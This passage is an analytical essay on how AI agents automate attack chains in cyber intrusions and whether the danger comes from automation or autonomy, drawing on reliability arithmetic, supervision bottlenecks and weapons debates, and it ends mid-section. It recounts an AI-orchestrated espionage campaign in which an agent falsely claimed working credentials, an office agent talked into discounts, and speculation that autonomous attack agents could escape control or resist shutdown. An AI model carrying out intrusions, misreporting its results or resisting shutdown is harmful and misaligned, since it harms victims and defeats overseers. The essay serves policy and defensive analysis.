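# Malicious Use of AI Agents to Automate Chains of Attacks, and Whether the Danger Depends on Autonomy

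## Attack chains, AI agents, automation and autonomy

An attack, whether on a computer network or with a weapon, usually takes several steps. Somebody has to find a target, get in, and do several other jobs before any harm or profit results, and until recently most of those jobs needed a skilled person. AI agents, which are language models that use tools and act over many steps towards a goal, can now do many of these jobs, and sometimes the whole series. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment for policymakers, defines malicious use as using something, such as an AI system, to cause harm intentionally. Few people doubt that agents make malicious use easier, but there is disagreement about why, partly because writers on the subject use "automated" and "autonomous" as if they meant the same thing.

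### Why analysts speak of a chain

An attack chain is the sequence of tasks that must all succeed for an attack to reach its goal. In a network intrusion, the stages are broadly to find a target, enter, spread, take or damage something, and, if the attacker is a criminal, turn the result into money. The stages vary, since some intruders want only the first machine they reach, which they use to get to another target.

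The idea of an attack chain comes from the American military, whose targeting doctrine describes a "kill chain" that runs from finding a target to assessing the strike. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, who worked at the defence company Lockheed Martin, applied it to computer intrusions in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011). They called the process a chain "because any one deficiency will interrupt the entire process", so a defender can stop an attack by blocking any one stage. They concluded from this that attackers have no inherent advantage, contrary to the conventional wisdom of the time.

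That conclusion needs a qualification, which Hutchins and colleagues partly supply. Breaking the chain ends one attempt, but the attackers they had in mind made repeated attempts, adjusting each time. The defender's advantage therefore depends on how many resources a new attempt requires. They argue that attackers have to reuse tools and infrastructure to keep intrusions economical, and that defenders can learn to recognise what is reused. If machines greatly reduce the resources needed for new attempts, this part of the argument weakens, though breaking the chain still ends an attempt.

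That logic also applies outside computing. Hutchins and colleagues mention earlier work that modelled attacks with improvised explosives in the same way, from the group's funding to the attack itself, so that authorities could look for the stage where intervening would help most.

### What an agent is and what orchestration adds

Computer scientists have used the word "agent" since the 1970s without agreeing on what it means. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two current definitions. OpenAI defines agents by the result, as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic defines them by control, as systems in which a language model directs its own process and use of tools. A system could meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's, and this difference matters a good deal for attacks.

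*The Law of Stop* (2026) distinguishes agents from ordinary chatbots by their direct access to tools such as browsers, file systems and outside services, which lets them take actions that a chatbot would only describe. For example, an agent can place the trades for an investment strategy that a chatbot could only explain. Agents work in a loop, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) breaks into gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. The model then uses that outcome in the next round. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into perception, a reasoning core, memory and action, but the engineering can be quite simple. Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* (December 2024) describes agents as typically just language models using tools in a loop.

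A long job usually needs orchestration, because one call to a model carries no record of what other calls have done. Orchestration is software that passes work between models and tools and keeps track of the state of the whole operation. It addresses a failure that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists for AI systems in long attack sequences, which is losing track of where the operation stands.

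Orchestration can work in two ways. In what Anthropic calls a workflow, code that a person wrote in advance fixes the path, and models do the work at each step. In what it calls an agent, the model chooses the path as it goes. Either kind may contain approval points, where the chain stops until a person decides. Developers often add automatic checks between the steps of a workflow, but these are not approval points because no person makes a decision.

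### Telling automation from autonomy

Task automation means that a machine does a task that a person used to do, regardless of who decides what comes next. System autonomy means that the system chooses its next steps, and perhaps its targets, without asking a person. A dishwasher, for example, automates washing dishes but has no autonomy.

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have used a scale of automation for decades. According to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), it began with Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea work. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, refined it by separating four functions: taking in information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. A machine can take over each function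 to a different degree. When choosing an action, a person at the lowest level gets no help from the machine. In the middle of the scale, the machine proposes an action and carries it out if the person approves; one level up, it acts unless the person vetoes in time. At the top, it decides and acts while ignoring the person.

The advantage of this model is that it rates the automation of each function separately instead of giving one overall number. System autonomy is, roughly, a high level of automation in one function, choosing the action. Tasks can therefore be heavily automated with little system autonomy, as when a machine gathers information, analyses it and carries out actions with hardly any human labour, but a person still makes every choice.

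*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead ranks agents by the role left to the user. At the lowest level, the user is an operator, who directs the work and calls on the agent for help. At the second, the user is a collaborator, who plans and works alongside the agent, and at the third, a consultant, whose advice the agent seeks while it leads. At the fourth, the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it meets an obstacle or needs consent for a consequential action. At the highest level, the user is an observer, who can only watch and press an emergency off-switch.

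Their main claim is that the level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. To show this, they describe how one agent, with the same model, tools and request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI), would behave at each of the five levels. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools built for agents, also attributes an agent's autonomy to how someone has configured the system rather than to which tools it has, and in malicious use the attacker may well be the one who configures it.

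Explicit autonomy is autonomy that an operator or designer has deliberately given to a system. It differs from the lack of supervision that results when people join automated tasks together and leave nobody in between. An outsider who saw only that a chain ran from start to finish without a human decision could not tell the two apart.

### One intrusion done four ways

Suppose somebody wants to break into an organisation's network and steal data. The target and methods do not matter here and stay the same throughout, while the division of labour changes.

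| How the intrusion is done | Who carries out the tasks | Who picks the next step | Where the work stops for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | The person | The person | At every step |
| By a person consulting a chatbot | The person, with the model's advice | The person | At every step |
| By a fixed script that calls models in order | Models and tools | The script's author, before the run | Only where the author put a stop |
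| By an agent that picks its own steps | The agent | The agent | Only where the operator asked for one |

The manual intrusion is close to what Hutchins and colleagues described in 2011, where people typed commands into the victim's network themselves. Even those attackers typically used an automated tool for part of the preparation, so an entirely manual attack is somewhat idealised.

When an attacker uses a chatbot, the model may do most of the analysis, but the attacker still carries out every action at their own speed. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) calls this arrangement "AI-in-the-loop" because the human makes the final decision and the machine supplies advice. Feng and colleagues would classify the attacker as an operator, the user's role at their lowest level of autonomy.

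The scales disagree about how to classify the script. Anthropic's definition makes it a workflow rather than an agent. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo et al., 2025) puts systems that follow predefined scripts on the lowest of its five levels of autonomy and rates their security risk as low. But Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. A script that runs all night unattended would score very high on that definition, though it would poorly fit their description of the top level, where the agent makes its own plans. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) treats autonomy as having several dimensions, including self-directedness and self-sufficiency. This seems the best way to resolve the disagreement, because the script is self-sufficient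 but not self-directed.

So the script has no explicit autonomy, since nobody gave it any freedom to choose, yet it may go through the whole chain unsupervised. This is possible because code now handles each hand-off that a person used to handle. Long before language models, the early threats to computer networks were self-propagating programs that also ran unattended and followed fixed rules. Hutchins and colleagues report that anti-virus technology greatly reduced that risk, and that the manually operated intrusions that became prominent later were harder to stop. A script that calls language models falls somewhere between the two, because the order of its steps is fixed but the work within each step can adapt to whatever the model finds.

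The agent can also change the order of the steps, and if one approach fails, it can try another that the attacker never thought of. Its place on Feng and colleagues' scale depends on the attacker's role, which can range from consultant to observer. In the espionage campaign reported in November 2025, for instance, people made only the critical decisions, which is roughly the approver's role.

Feng and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that an approver provides much protection. First, a user who has stopped paying attention may approve whatever appears. Second, if an agent fails at a dangerous task alone but succeeds once a user gives a simple approval, they judge the risk to be similar to that of an agent that needs no approval. The second reason matters more in malicious use than in ordinary use, because the person approving wants the attack to succeed.

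The line between script and agent is also less sharp than in the table. In one common workflow, a model classifies each input to select one of several prepared branches. In another, a central model breaks the job into subtasks that nobody specified beforehand and assigns them to other models. Anthropic calls both workflows, but by the definition of system autonomy above, the first has a little autonomy and the second has a fair amount.

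### Malicious use and two neighbouring problems

In malicious use, the operator of an AI agent wants to cause harm, and the agent causes it by following instructions. Much of the literature on "agent security" concerns other dangers, such as an outsider manipulating an agent that works for someone else, or an agent misbehaving without anyone having asked it to.

A harmless experiment shows both an agent misbehaving on its own and outsiders manipulating it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts how Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and at one point proposed, without being asked, to deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer. Employees also talked it into steep discounts, a very mild form of manipulation by outsiders. The operator had no bad intentions in either case, and the paper accordingly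 treats unreliable performance and malicious misuse as separate legal problems.

The categories can overlap. An attacker may hijack another organisation's agent and use it for one task in a longer chain, which makes the hijacking a step in a malicious operation. The categories still need separating because evidence about one does not necessarily apply to another. Su and colleagues find that risk rises with each level of autonomy, but the risks they describe are mostly corrupted memory, misused tools and agents that drift from their goals. Their finding does not show that a criminal's agent becomes more dangerous to its victims for the same reasons.

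### Two positions on the source of the danger

One position is that the danger of malicious use comes from autonomy, meaning the system's freedom to choose its own steps. If this is right, the agent in the example should be much more dangerous than the script, even if the same models do the same tasks. Having a person really make the choices should then remove much of the danger, and rules should single out systems that act on their own. Feng and colleagues note that some researchers even say nobody should develop fully autonomous agents.

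The rival position is that the danger comes from automating tasks. On this view, the danger depends on how many tasks in the chain no longer take up a skilled person's time, and it matters little whether a model, a script or a criminal chooses the next one. A script and an agent should then be about equally dangerous wherever both can complete the attack. An attacker who makes every important decision but has machines do nearly all the work should be almost as dangerous as one who leaves the decisions to the machines too.

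Statements that seem to favour one side but fit both are easy to find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that fully automated cyberattacks would remove the bottleneck of human involvement and so might allow attacks on a much greater scale. But the person in an attack chain is a bottleneck both in carrying out the tasks and in deciding what comes next. A fully automated attack removes both limits at once, so we can't tell from it which one had been holding the attacker back.

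## Theory: how reliability, cost and human attention set the scale of a chain

Simple arithmetic helps to separate the two ways a person limits an attack chain, by doing the work and by making the decisions. The reliability of the steps determines how often a chain succeeds. The money and human time each attempt takes determine how many attempts an attacker can make. These calculations apply to any chain of tasks, whatever the technique.

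### From one step to the whole chain

If a chain has n steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole chain succeeds with probability pⁿ. A chain of 32 steps succeeds about 3% of the time if each step has a 90% chance of success, 19% if each has a 95% chance, and 72% if each has a 99% chance.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated corporate network attack of this length. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that one model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and another in 3 of 10. By the formula, those results correspond to per-step success rates of about 98.4% and 96.3%, so a difference of about two percentage points per step is enough to double the completion rate. Ten attempts are too few for precise estimates, and the per-step figures include any mistakes that the models repaired.

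*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to show that the longest chain a model can complete at a chosen success rate s is ln(s)/ln(p) steps. At a 50% success rate, a model that gets 99% of steps right can complete 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right can complete 693. An improvement that would hardly show up in a test of single steps therefore makes the feasible chain ten times longer.

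Retries have a similar effect. If the attacker's system detects each failure and can try each step twice, a step fails only when both tries fail, with probability (1 − p)². A success rate of 0.90 per step becomes 0.99, and the 32-step chain's chance of success rises from 3.4% to 72%. This adds little work, since only one step in ten needs a second try. Restarting the whole chain after a failure helps much less, because two complete attempts at 3.4% each give under 7%.

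The calculation assumes that the system notices its failures and that the second try has a fresh chance of working. Both assumptions are doubtful for current agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems on ordinary tasks. The original mistake typically came about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the agents' record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, but in most of those cases no agent acted on it. Going back to an earlier point would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

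Wang and colleagues studied only failures and used a language model to annotate them. Their sample excludes any run that a retry rescued, so their figures can't be used to estimate how often retries work. But we can calculate the effect of undetected failures. If a system detects only half of its failures, one retry raises a step's success rate from 0.90 to 0.945 instead of 0.99, and the chain succeeds 16% of the time instead of 72%.

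### Many targets and the cost of a success

An attacker who tries N targets can expect Np successes, where p is the probability that the chain succeeds. The average cost per success is the cost of an attempt divided by p. The table assumes 1,000 targets and a cost of $100 per attempt, or $110 if the attacker pays for retries.

| Success per step | Success of a 32-step chain | Expected successes over 1,000 targets | Cost per success |
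|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3% | 34 | about $2,900 |
| 0.95 | 19% | 194 | about $520 |
| 0.99 | 72% | 725 | about $140 |
| 0.90, with one retry per step | 72% | 725 | about $150 |

A chain that fails 97% of the time may look harmless in a test but still make money for a criminal who doesn't care who the victim is. If each success brings in $10,000, even the chain in the worst row of the table is profitable. But a spy who needs access to one particular ministry gains nothing from 34 successes elsewhere, and repeated attempts on that ministry may all fail for the same reason.

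A successful run can cost much less than the project that produced it. AISI reports that, in defensive research, a model found a five-step attack for under £150 in tokens, the units of text that model developers charge for. The whole project used up to £1,000 in tokens, partly because it tested several models for comparison. Neither figure includes the engineers' time.

Attackers can also make a chain more reliable by paying for more computing. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) compared seven models at different computing budgets and found that performance rose with the logarithm of the computing used per run, with no plateau in the range tested. Each equal gain therefore requires multiplying the budget by the same factor, so an attacker may succeed most cheaply by running a mediocre chain many times.

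### Where independence fails

Real steps are not independent, so the simple formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's success rate. It underestimates the rate when targets differ in difficulty. Suppose steps succeed 99% of the time against half of the targets and 81% of the time against the rest. The average is still 90%, but the 32-step chain now succeeds against 36% of targets instead of 3%, and nearly all of the successes come from the easy half.

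Other dependencies reduce the attacker's chance of success. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave a small reasoning model chains of simple arithmetic in which every step could be checked. When the task was 24 steps long, 697 of 800 runs got every step right. When the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step task, only 573 of 800 runs got them all right. Most of the drop seems to have come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. The effect also appeared in a model from a second family. So a step's success rate can depend on the length of the chain, which the formula does not account for.

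Errors can also cause further errors. Sinha and colleagues inserted mistakes into the record of a model's earlier answers, and the model then made more mistakes of its own. Making models larger didn't fix this, but models that reason before answering were largely unaffected.

Success rates from separate tests therefore can't simply be multiplied together. The security company Irregular, introducing its benchmark *CyScenarioBench*, notes that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they must sequence them or deal with errors they caused themselves. Irregular concludes that single-task tests underestimate the risk. But this particular failure seems to imply that they overestimate it, since multiplying the separate scores would overstate the chain's chance of success.

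None of these experiments included an active defender. In a real attack, a failed step may alert the defender, making the retry and every later step less likely to succeed.

### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

To use a formula based on steps, somebody has to decide what counts as a step. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) avoids this by measuring a task by how long a human would need for it. It proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each of those human minutes, whatever it has already done. The agent's success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and each agent has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a human one hour has a 25% chance of completing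 one that takes two hours.

Ord used data from the research organisation METR on 170 tasks, mostly in software and related fields. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that it completes at a given success rate. Under Ord's model, which assumes a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. METR's own paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found 80% horizons a quarter to a sixth as long as 50% horizons, a somewhat bigger drop than Ord's model predicts. It had too little data to measure horizons at 95% or above.

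In February 2026, Ord changed his mind. His *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* accepted a new analysis of METR's data, in which a more flexible curve showed failure rates falling during a task for every model. With the typical shape he reports, an agent that succeeds half the time on a one-hour task would succeed about 35% of the time on a two-hour task, instead of the 25% implied by a constant failure rate. But the same curve predicts lower success on short tasks, and its 99% horizon (the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time) is less than a thousandth of its 50% horizon. A different curve fits the data about as well and gives a 99% horizon 20 times longer, so Ord calls such high-reliability horizons "deeply uncertain".

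Zhao then showed that success rates plotted against task length can't establish that an agent's failure rate falls during a task. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, agents fail early on the hard ones, and the successes on long tasks come mostly from the easy ones. The average failure rate then appears to fall even if it is constant within every task. Ord had raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

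Repeated runs of the same task contain more information. Zhao reanalysed METR's repeated runs and found no evidence of a falling rate, and for some of the strongest models the runs suggested a rising one. However, this reading assumes that the first steps of a long task are as hard as they would be in a short one, and that assumption failed in the arithmetic experiment.

This matters for how an attacker would best organise a chain. *On Economics of ASI Agents*, an effective altruism forum post that excludes misuse from its scope, argues that splitting a long plan among several agents is worse than letting one agent retry, because failure rates are highest at the start and each new agent begins there.

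In Zhao's arithmetic tests, by contrast, a model given the second half of a long task as a fresh task, with the correct intermediate value, made errors at about the rate of a short task. But something has to check that value. Theory alone therefore can't establish whether a single agent running the whole chain would be more reliable than orchestration that hands out short tasks.

### Risk models that go stage by stage

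Some researchers have tried to replace the single p with an estimate for each stage. The most detailed attempt for cyber misuse comes from the organisation SaferAI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each calculates expected yearly damage as

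number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success.

The probability of success is the product of one term per stage. Each term is the chance of succeeding at that stage given success at the previous one, so the stages don't have to be independent. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier study, used the same idea in a simpler scenario with six steps. To estimate uplift, Murray and colleagues compare a world without useful AI to one in which attackers have a model that can solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty.

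The structure of the risk models is sensible, but their numerical inputs are weak. Attackers publish little about their failures, so the baseline relies on sparse data that is often several years old. Two benchmarks stand in for all of AI's capabilities, and neither tests social engineering. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Those nine estimated the uplift for only one of the nine risk models, which covers ransomware against small businesses. For the other eight, a language model produced the estimates by simulating five fictional experts.

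For the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times larger than the simulated experts'.

Some of the results are also hard to believe. In the espionage model, late-2025 AI capabilities reduced the expected damage. Murray and colleagues say this is partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly because those experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average. The models also leave out how defenders would respond. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, which seems right.

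The comparisons between factors are more interesting, though they have the same problems. Risk rose in seven of the nine models with the AI of the time, and no single factor explained most of the increase across them. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. If that result held up, it would be evidence against the view that automation matters mainly because it lets each attacker strike more often. But the simulated experts' reasons included a lack of infrastructure and a greater risk of being caught, and it is unclear how well a language model can judge either.

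A second model, in GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, divides risk into attackers' capability, their willingness and the resulting damage. It relies on historical cases and a pilot survey. Respondents' median estimates of yearly damage rose two- to fivefold when they assumed that the capability to develop elite exploits had become widely available. That range is wide, and the increase depends heavily on the assumption.

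SaferAI's formula has no term for autonomy. Letting a system choose its own steps would raise the estimate only if it changed one of the formula's four factors, for example by enabling people who can't plan an attack to attempt one. Murray and colleagues mention that AI help with planning could increase the number of capable attackers or of attempts, but their benchmarks don't measure this effect separately.

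### Human attention as the bottleneck

Human time limits a chain even when every step is reliable. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the general point about computers in 1967: speeding up one part of a job helps only until the remaining part takes up most of the time. If people keep a share h of the work, which nobody can do in parallel with the rest, and machines do the remainder m times faster than people would, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

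1 / (h + (1 − h)/m).

The overall speed-up can't exceed 1/h, where h is the share of the work that people keep, however fast the machines are. If people keep 10% of the work, the limit is tenfold, and if they keep 20%, it is fivefold. Machines 100 times faster than people come close to these limits, with speed-ups of 9.2 and 4.8.

The 10 to 20% range is an estimate from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) of people's share of the total effort in that campaign. It fits Amdahl's formula only loosely, because h is a share of the time the job would take if people did all of it, whereas Anthropic estimated a share of the effort in an operation that was already largely automated.

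The need for human review also limits the speed of one operation. A person can review one target while the machines work on another, so the number of operations per person depends on how long the machines can work between reviews. Anthropic gives times for two parts of the campaign.

| Part of the operation | Machine time | Human review | Machine minutes per human minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness and getting in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 6–120 |
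| Extracting data | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 6–72 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. One end of its range combines the shortest machine time with the longest review, and the other combines the longest machine time with the shortest review. If longer runs need longer reviews, which seems more likely, the ratio is between 18 and 30.

Robotics researchers have a measure for this called fan-out, the number of robots one person can control. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) calculates it by adding the time a robot can safely go without attention to the time an interaction takes, then dividing the sum by the interaction time. With Anthropic's figures, the formula gives 7 to 121 operations per person, or 19 to 31 if review time grows with machine time.

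Experience with robots suggests staying near the lower end. The same paper cites work in which one operator commanded 8 to 12 robots at once, and *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes an earlier study in which adding robots beyond about eight brought little further benefit. But the plateau depends on the task, and the 2014 paper found no plateau for some tasks. Robots may also need attention every few minutes, while the agents in Anthropic's table worked for hours.

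The formula assumes that reviews never coincide and that the person can switch between operations instantly. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of drone supervision, counts the time an operator needs to regain awareness of the situation, about five seconds, as part of each interaction. Somebody returning to a half-finished network intrusion would presumably need longer. Adding ten minutes to every review in Anthropic's table reduces the range from 7–121 operations to 4–25.

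Hurrying the reviews saves time, but *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that the quality of human review can fall when requests for approval come too often or under time pressure. In the espionage campaign, the model sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. A reviewer who approves everything in two minutes would let such errors through to the next stage.

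### What changes when the last approval point goes

Removing approval points one at a time raises fan-out gradually, until removing the last one ends the limit set by human attention. If an operation takes two hours of machine time and each approval takes five minutes, one person can supervise 9 operations at once with three approval points, 13 with two and 25 with one. With none, the number of operations depends on money, computing power, access to models, the supply of targets and how quickly defenders notice. Without approvals, an operation also doesn't wait for people who are asleep or busy, so human review no longer limits its speed.

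Removing the last approval matters much more for mass attacks than for attacks on a few chosen targets. In this example, an attacker with 20 targets would gain some speed but no capacity, since one person could already supervise all 20. An attacker with 50 targets could find a second supervisor. An attacker with 10,000 targets would need 400 supervisors, and few criminal groups could recruit that many.

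Removing human approval does not make the steps more reliable, and the chain may succeed less often if the reviewer had been catching false results. Suppose that 25 supervised operations succeed 60% of the time, giving 15 successes. If the rate falls to 20% without the reviewer, the attacker needs 75 operations for the same 15 successes. At $100 per attempt, the cost of each success rises from about $167 to $500, before subtracting any savings on the reviewer's time. That may still be worthwhile for someone with thousands of possible victims, but it is a bad trade for a spy who has a single target and must avoid being noticed.

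If the rest of an attack chain is automated but a person still has to choose the victims or turn stolen data into money, that work becomes the new bottleneck.

Taking the last approval point out of a fixed script frees as much human time as taking it out of an agent's loop, so the gain in capacity doesn't require an agent that picks its own steps. In these calculations, the agent's freedom to choose helps the attacker only if it makes the chain more likely to succeed, for instance because the agent can find another route when a step fails, or if it replaces planning that a person would otherwise do.

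## Theory: arguments over whether the danger needs autonomy

Autonomy seems to matter little to an attacker if a fixed script frees as much human time as an agent that picks its own steps. A well-known argument that it does matter comes from the debate about weapons. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, campaigns for a treaty against lethal autonomous weapons, which can find, select and attack people without human intervention.

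### Russell's argument from scale

*Robots in war* (Russell, 2016) argues that autonomous weapons are dangerous because they are scalable, meaning that their users can increase their impact just by having more of them. Many early objections to these weapons concerned accuracy, since a robot might mistake a child with a toy gun for a soldier. Russell came to think that this focus was a mistake.

One argument starts from the premise that a conventional weapon needs somebody to operate it, so the harm a group can do depends on how many people it can recruit and support.

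Premise 2: An autonomous weapon needs no supervisor after launch.

Premise 3: A few people can acquire and program a very large number of autonomous weapons.

Conclusion: A few people could do harm that used to require an army, which would shift power from states towards terrorists and criminals.

Russell writes that a million Kalashnikovs can kill a great many people only if there are a million soldiers to carry them and practically a whole state to support the soldiers. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a later essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, he adds that casualties from such weapons could rise smoothly from ten to a hundred thousand without crossing any obvious threshold. He also doesn't expect unreliability to protect the victims, because a weapon that works 80% of the time is good enough by military standards and an attacker could always send three. If the three fail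 independently, the chance that at least one works is 99.2%.

Autonomy has a modest meaning here. Russell compares it to the autonomy of a chess program, whose programmers do not choose its moves. An autonomous weapon likewise acts on information from its camera that its operator did not have at launch. In evidence to the UK Parliament, Russell warned against more demanding definitions, such as one requiring human-level intelligence, which no weapon would meet.

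The argument has a gap, though, because its premises require only weapons that need no supervisor, whereas Russell's definition requires weapons that choose their targets. A fleet can fly without supervisors even if people have chosen all its destinations. The Modern War Institute notes that Intel flew 2,018 drones at once in 2018, up from 100 two years earlier, and display drones follow paths that somebody planned. The drones that struck Saudi oil facilities in 2019 probably flew to coordinates that somebody had entered beforehand, according to Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*.

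Russell could answer that coordinates work for an oil tank but not for a person, who moves. That seems right, and it suggests a narrower claim, that large-scale attacks require autonomy when each target requires a decision based on information nobody has at launch. The narrower claim also applies to computing, because an attacker usually doesn't know what a network contains before getting in.

Paul Scharre, who helped shape the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, objects to the scenario more than the logic. In 2017 Russell helped make *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which tiny drones kill politicians and students. Scharre's reply, *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), called the film great propaganda and a miserable failure as an argument for a ban. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes the four assumptions he disputes: that governments will mass-produce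 micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence works against them, that governments can't keep military weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks. Scharre thought chicken wire could defeat the drones in the film, but he conceded that nobody can keep the technology for crude versions from terrorists.

None of this contradicts the claim that removing supervisors removes a limit. Scharre argues that other limits would remain, such as manufacturing and defences. Manufacturing is a much weaker limit for software, since copying a program costs almost nothing, although running it costs something. The objection about defences also applies to software.

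Russell's latest warning doesn't depend on autonomy. Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) summarises an interview about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Russell said that within a year these models could pose a threat comparable to giving weapons to billions of people, because users could remove the safeguards and use the models to create biological weapons. In this scenario, a person decides each time to misuse a model, and the threat is large because so many people could do so.

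### Highly autonomous agents as a separate threat

In 2026, policy researchers made an argument about computer attacks that resembles Russell's. They were concerned about highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, systems that could plan and carry out complex attacks on well-defended networks for weeks or months without human supervision. To qualify, a system would have to be at least as capable as ten experienced hackers with several months and up to $1 million, which is about the level of a sophisticated criminal group. It would also have to keep itself running, for example by obtaining computing power.

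They think such an agent would be more than a better tool. It could work continuously and in many copies, so one attacker could mount operations that now take an organisation. Conventional malware often stops working once defenders learn to recognise it, but an agent could change its approach. Operators also have a motive to let it act unsupervised, because the more they do themselves, the easier it is to trace the attack to them. They might also lose control of it through a design flaw, an adversary's sabotage or unexpected interactions between agents, and it would then be an attacker in its own right that possibly nobody could switch off.

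These reasons depend on autonomy to very different degrees. A script can also run all night in many copies, but adapting after a failure requires some freedom to choose. Losing control may require less autonomy than it seems. Stuxnet, a worm aimed at Iranian nuclear facilities, spread to computers in several other countries long before AI agents existed. An autonomous system might also resist shutdown, which is a different problem from malicious use, even if it starts with malicious use.

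The definition also makes the argument hard to test because it combines great skill with complete independence. Comparing such an agent with weaker, supervised tools wouldn't show whether its skill or its independence made it dangerous. A system as capable as ten skilled hackers would be alarming even if it asked permission before every step.

### Automation without judgement: worms and spam

The Morris worm showed that an attack can reach a large scale without judgement. On 2 November 1988 it began copying itself across the early internet, and within a day it had infected thousands of computers, about a tenth of those connected. It was a fixed program that nobody supervised. Most computers then were open by default and had few security measures, so the worm could spread without a new method for each one.

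A defender of Russell could reply that the worm was autonomous because, once started, it found and attacked machines without human intervention. But if following a fixed rule counts as autonomy, then scripts are autonomous too, and the argument gives no reason to fear agents more than scripts.

The worm's author seems to have acted out of curiosity. A criminal has to earn something from each victim, and this is where automation becomes important. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, divides attacks by how their costs grow. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, calls an attack scalable if attacking twice as many people costs less than twice as much:

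C(2N) < 2C(N).

Spam is an example. A targeted attack, by contrast, takes effort for each person, so doubling the number of people doubles the effort. The reward for either kind of attack is N × Y × V, where N is the number of people attacked, Y is the share who fall for it, and V is the average amount the attacker gets from each victim.

Herley takes a real spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. Suppose it only broke even. For the same cost, an attacker who spends an hour of minimum-wage work on each person reaches 386 people, while the spammer reaches about 900,000 times as many. To earn as much, the targeted attacker has to make up that factor with a better success rate, richer victims or both. Herley cites research in which personalised phishing emails worked 72% of the time and generic ones 16%, which is only 4.5 times better. If personalisation could do no more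 than that, each victim would have to be worth about 200,000 times as much as the spammer's. (Spam succeeds so rarely that a skilled attacker might improve on it by much more.)

Targeted attackers look for the few people who are visibly worth the trouble. Herley thinks this is why most people never experience most attacks, however careless they are. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) argues that knowing a dog's name may open an occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

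In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016), Herley states that anything attackers can't completely automate, or that takes effort for each target, does not scale. This rule doesn't depend on autonomy, so it supports the view that the danger comes from automation. But it also gives a reason to care whether any person remains in the chain, because even one manual step makes the attackers' effort proportional to the number of victims.

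However, a proportional cost hardly matters if it is small enough. Using a language model also costs something for each victim, so an attack that relies on one still isn't scalable by Herley's definition. But at ten cents per victim, $2,800 pays for 28,000 tailored attacks instead of 386.

### Cheap tailoring

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that models reduce costs in just this way. They use a simple formula for the value of an attack to a criminal:

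value = (profit per exploit × number of victims) − cost of finding the vulnerability and developing the exploit.

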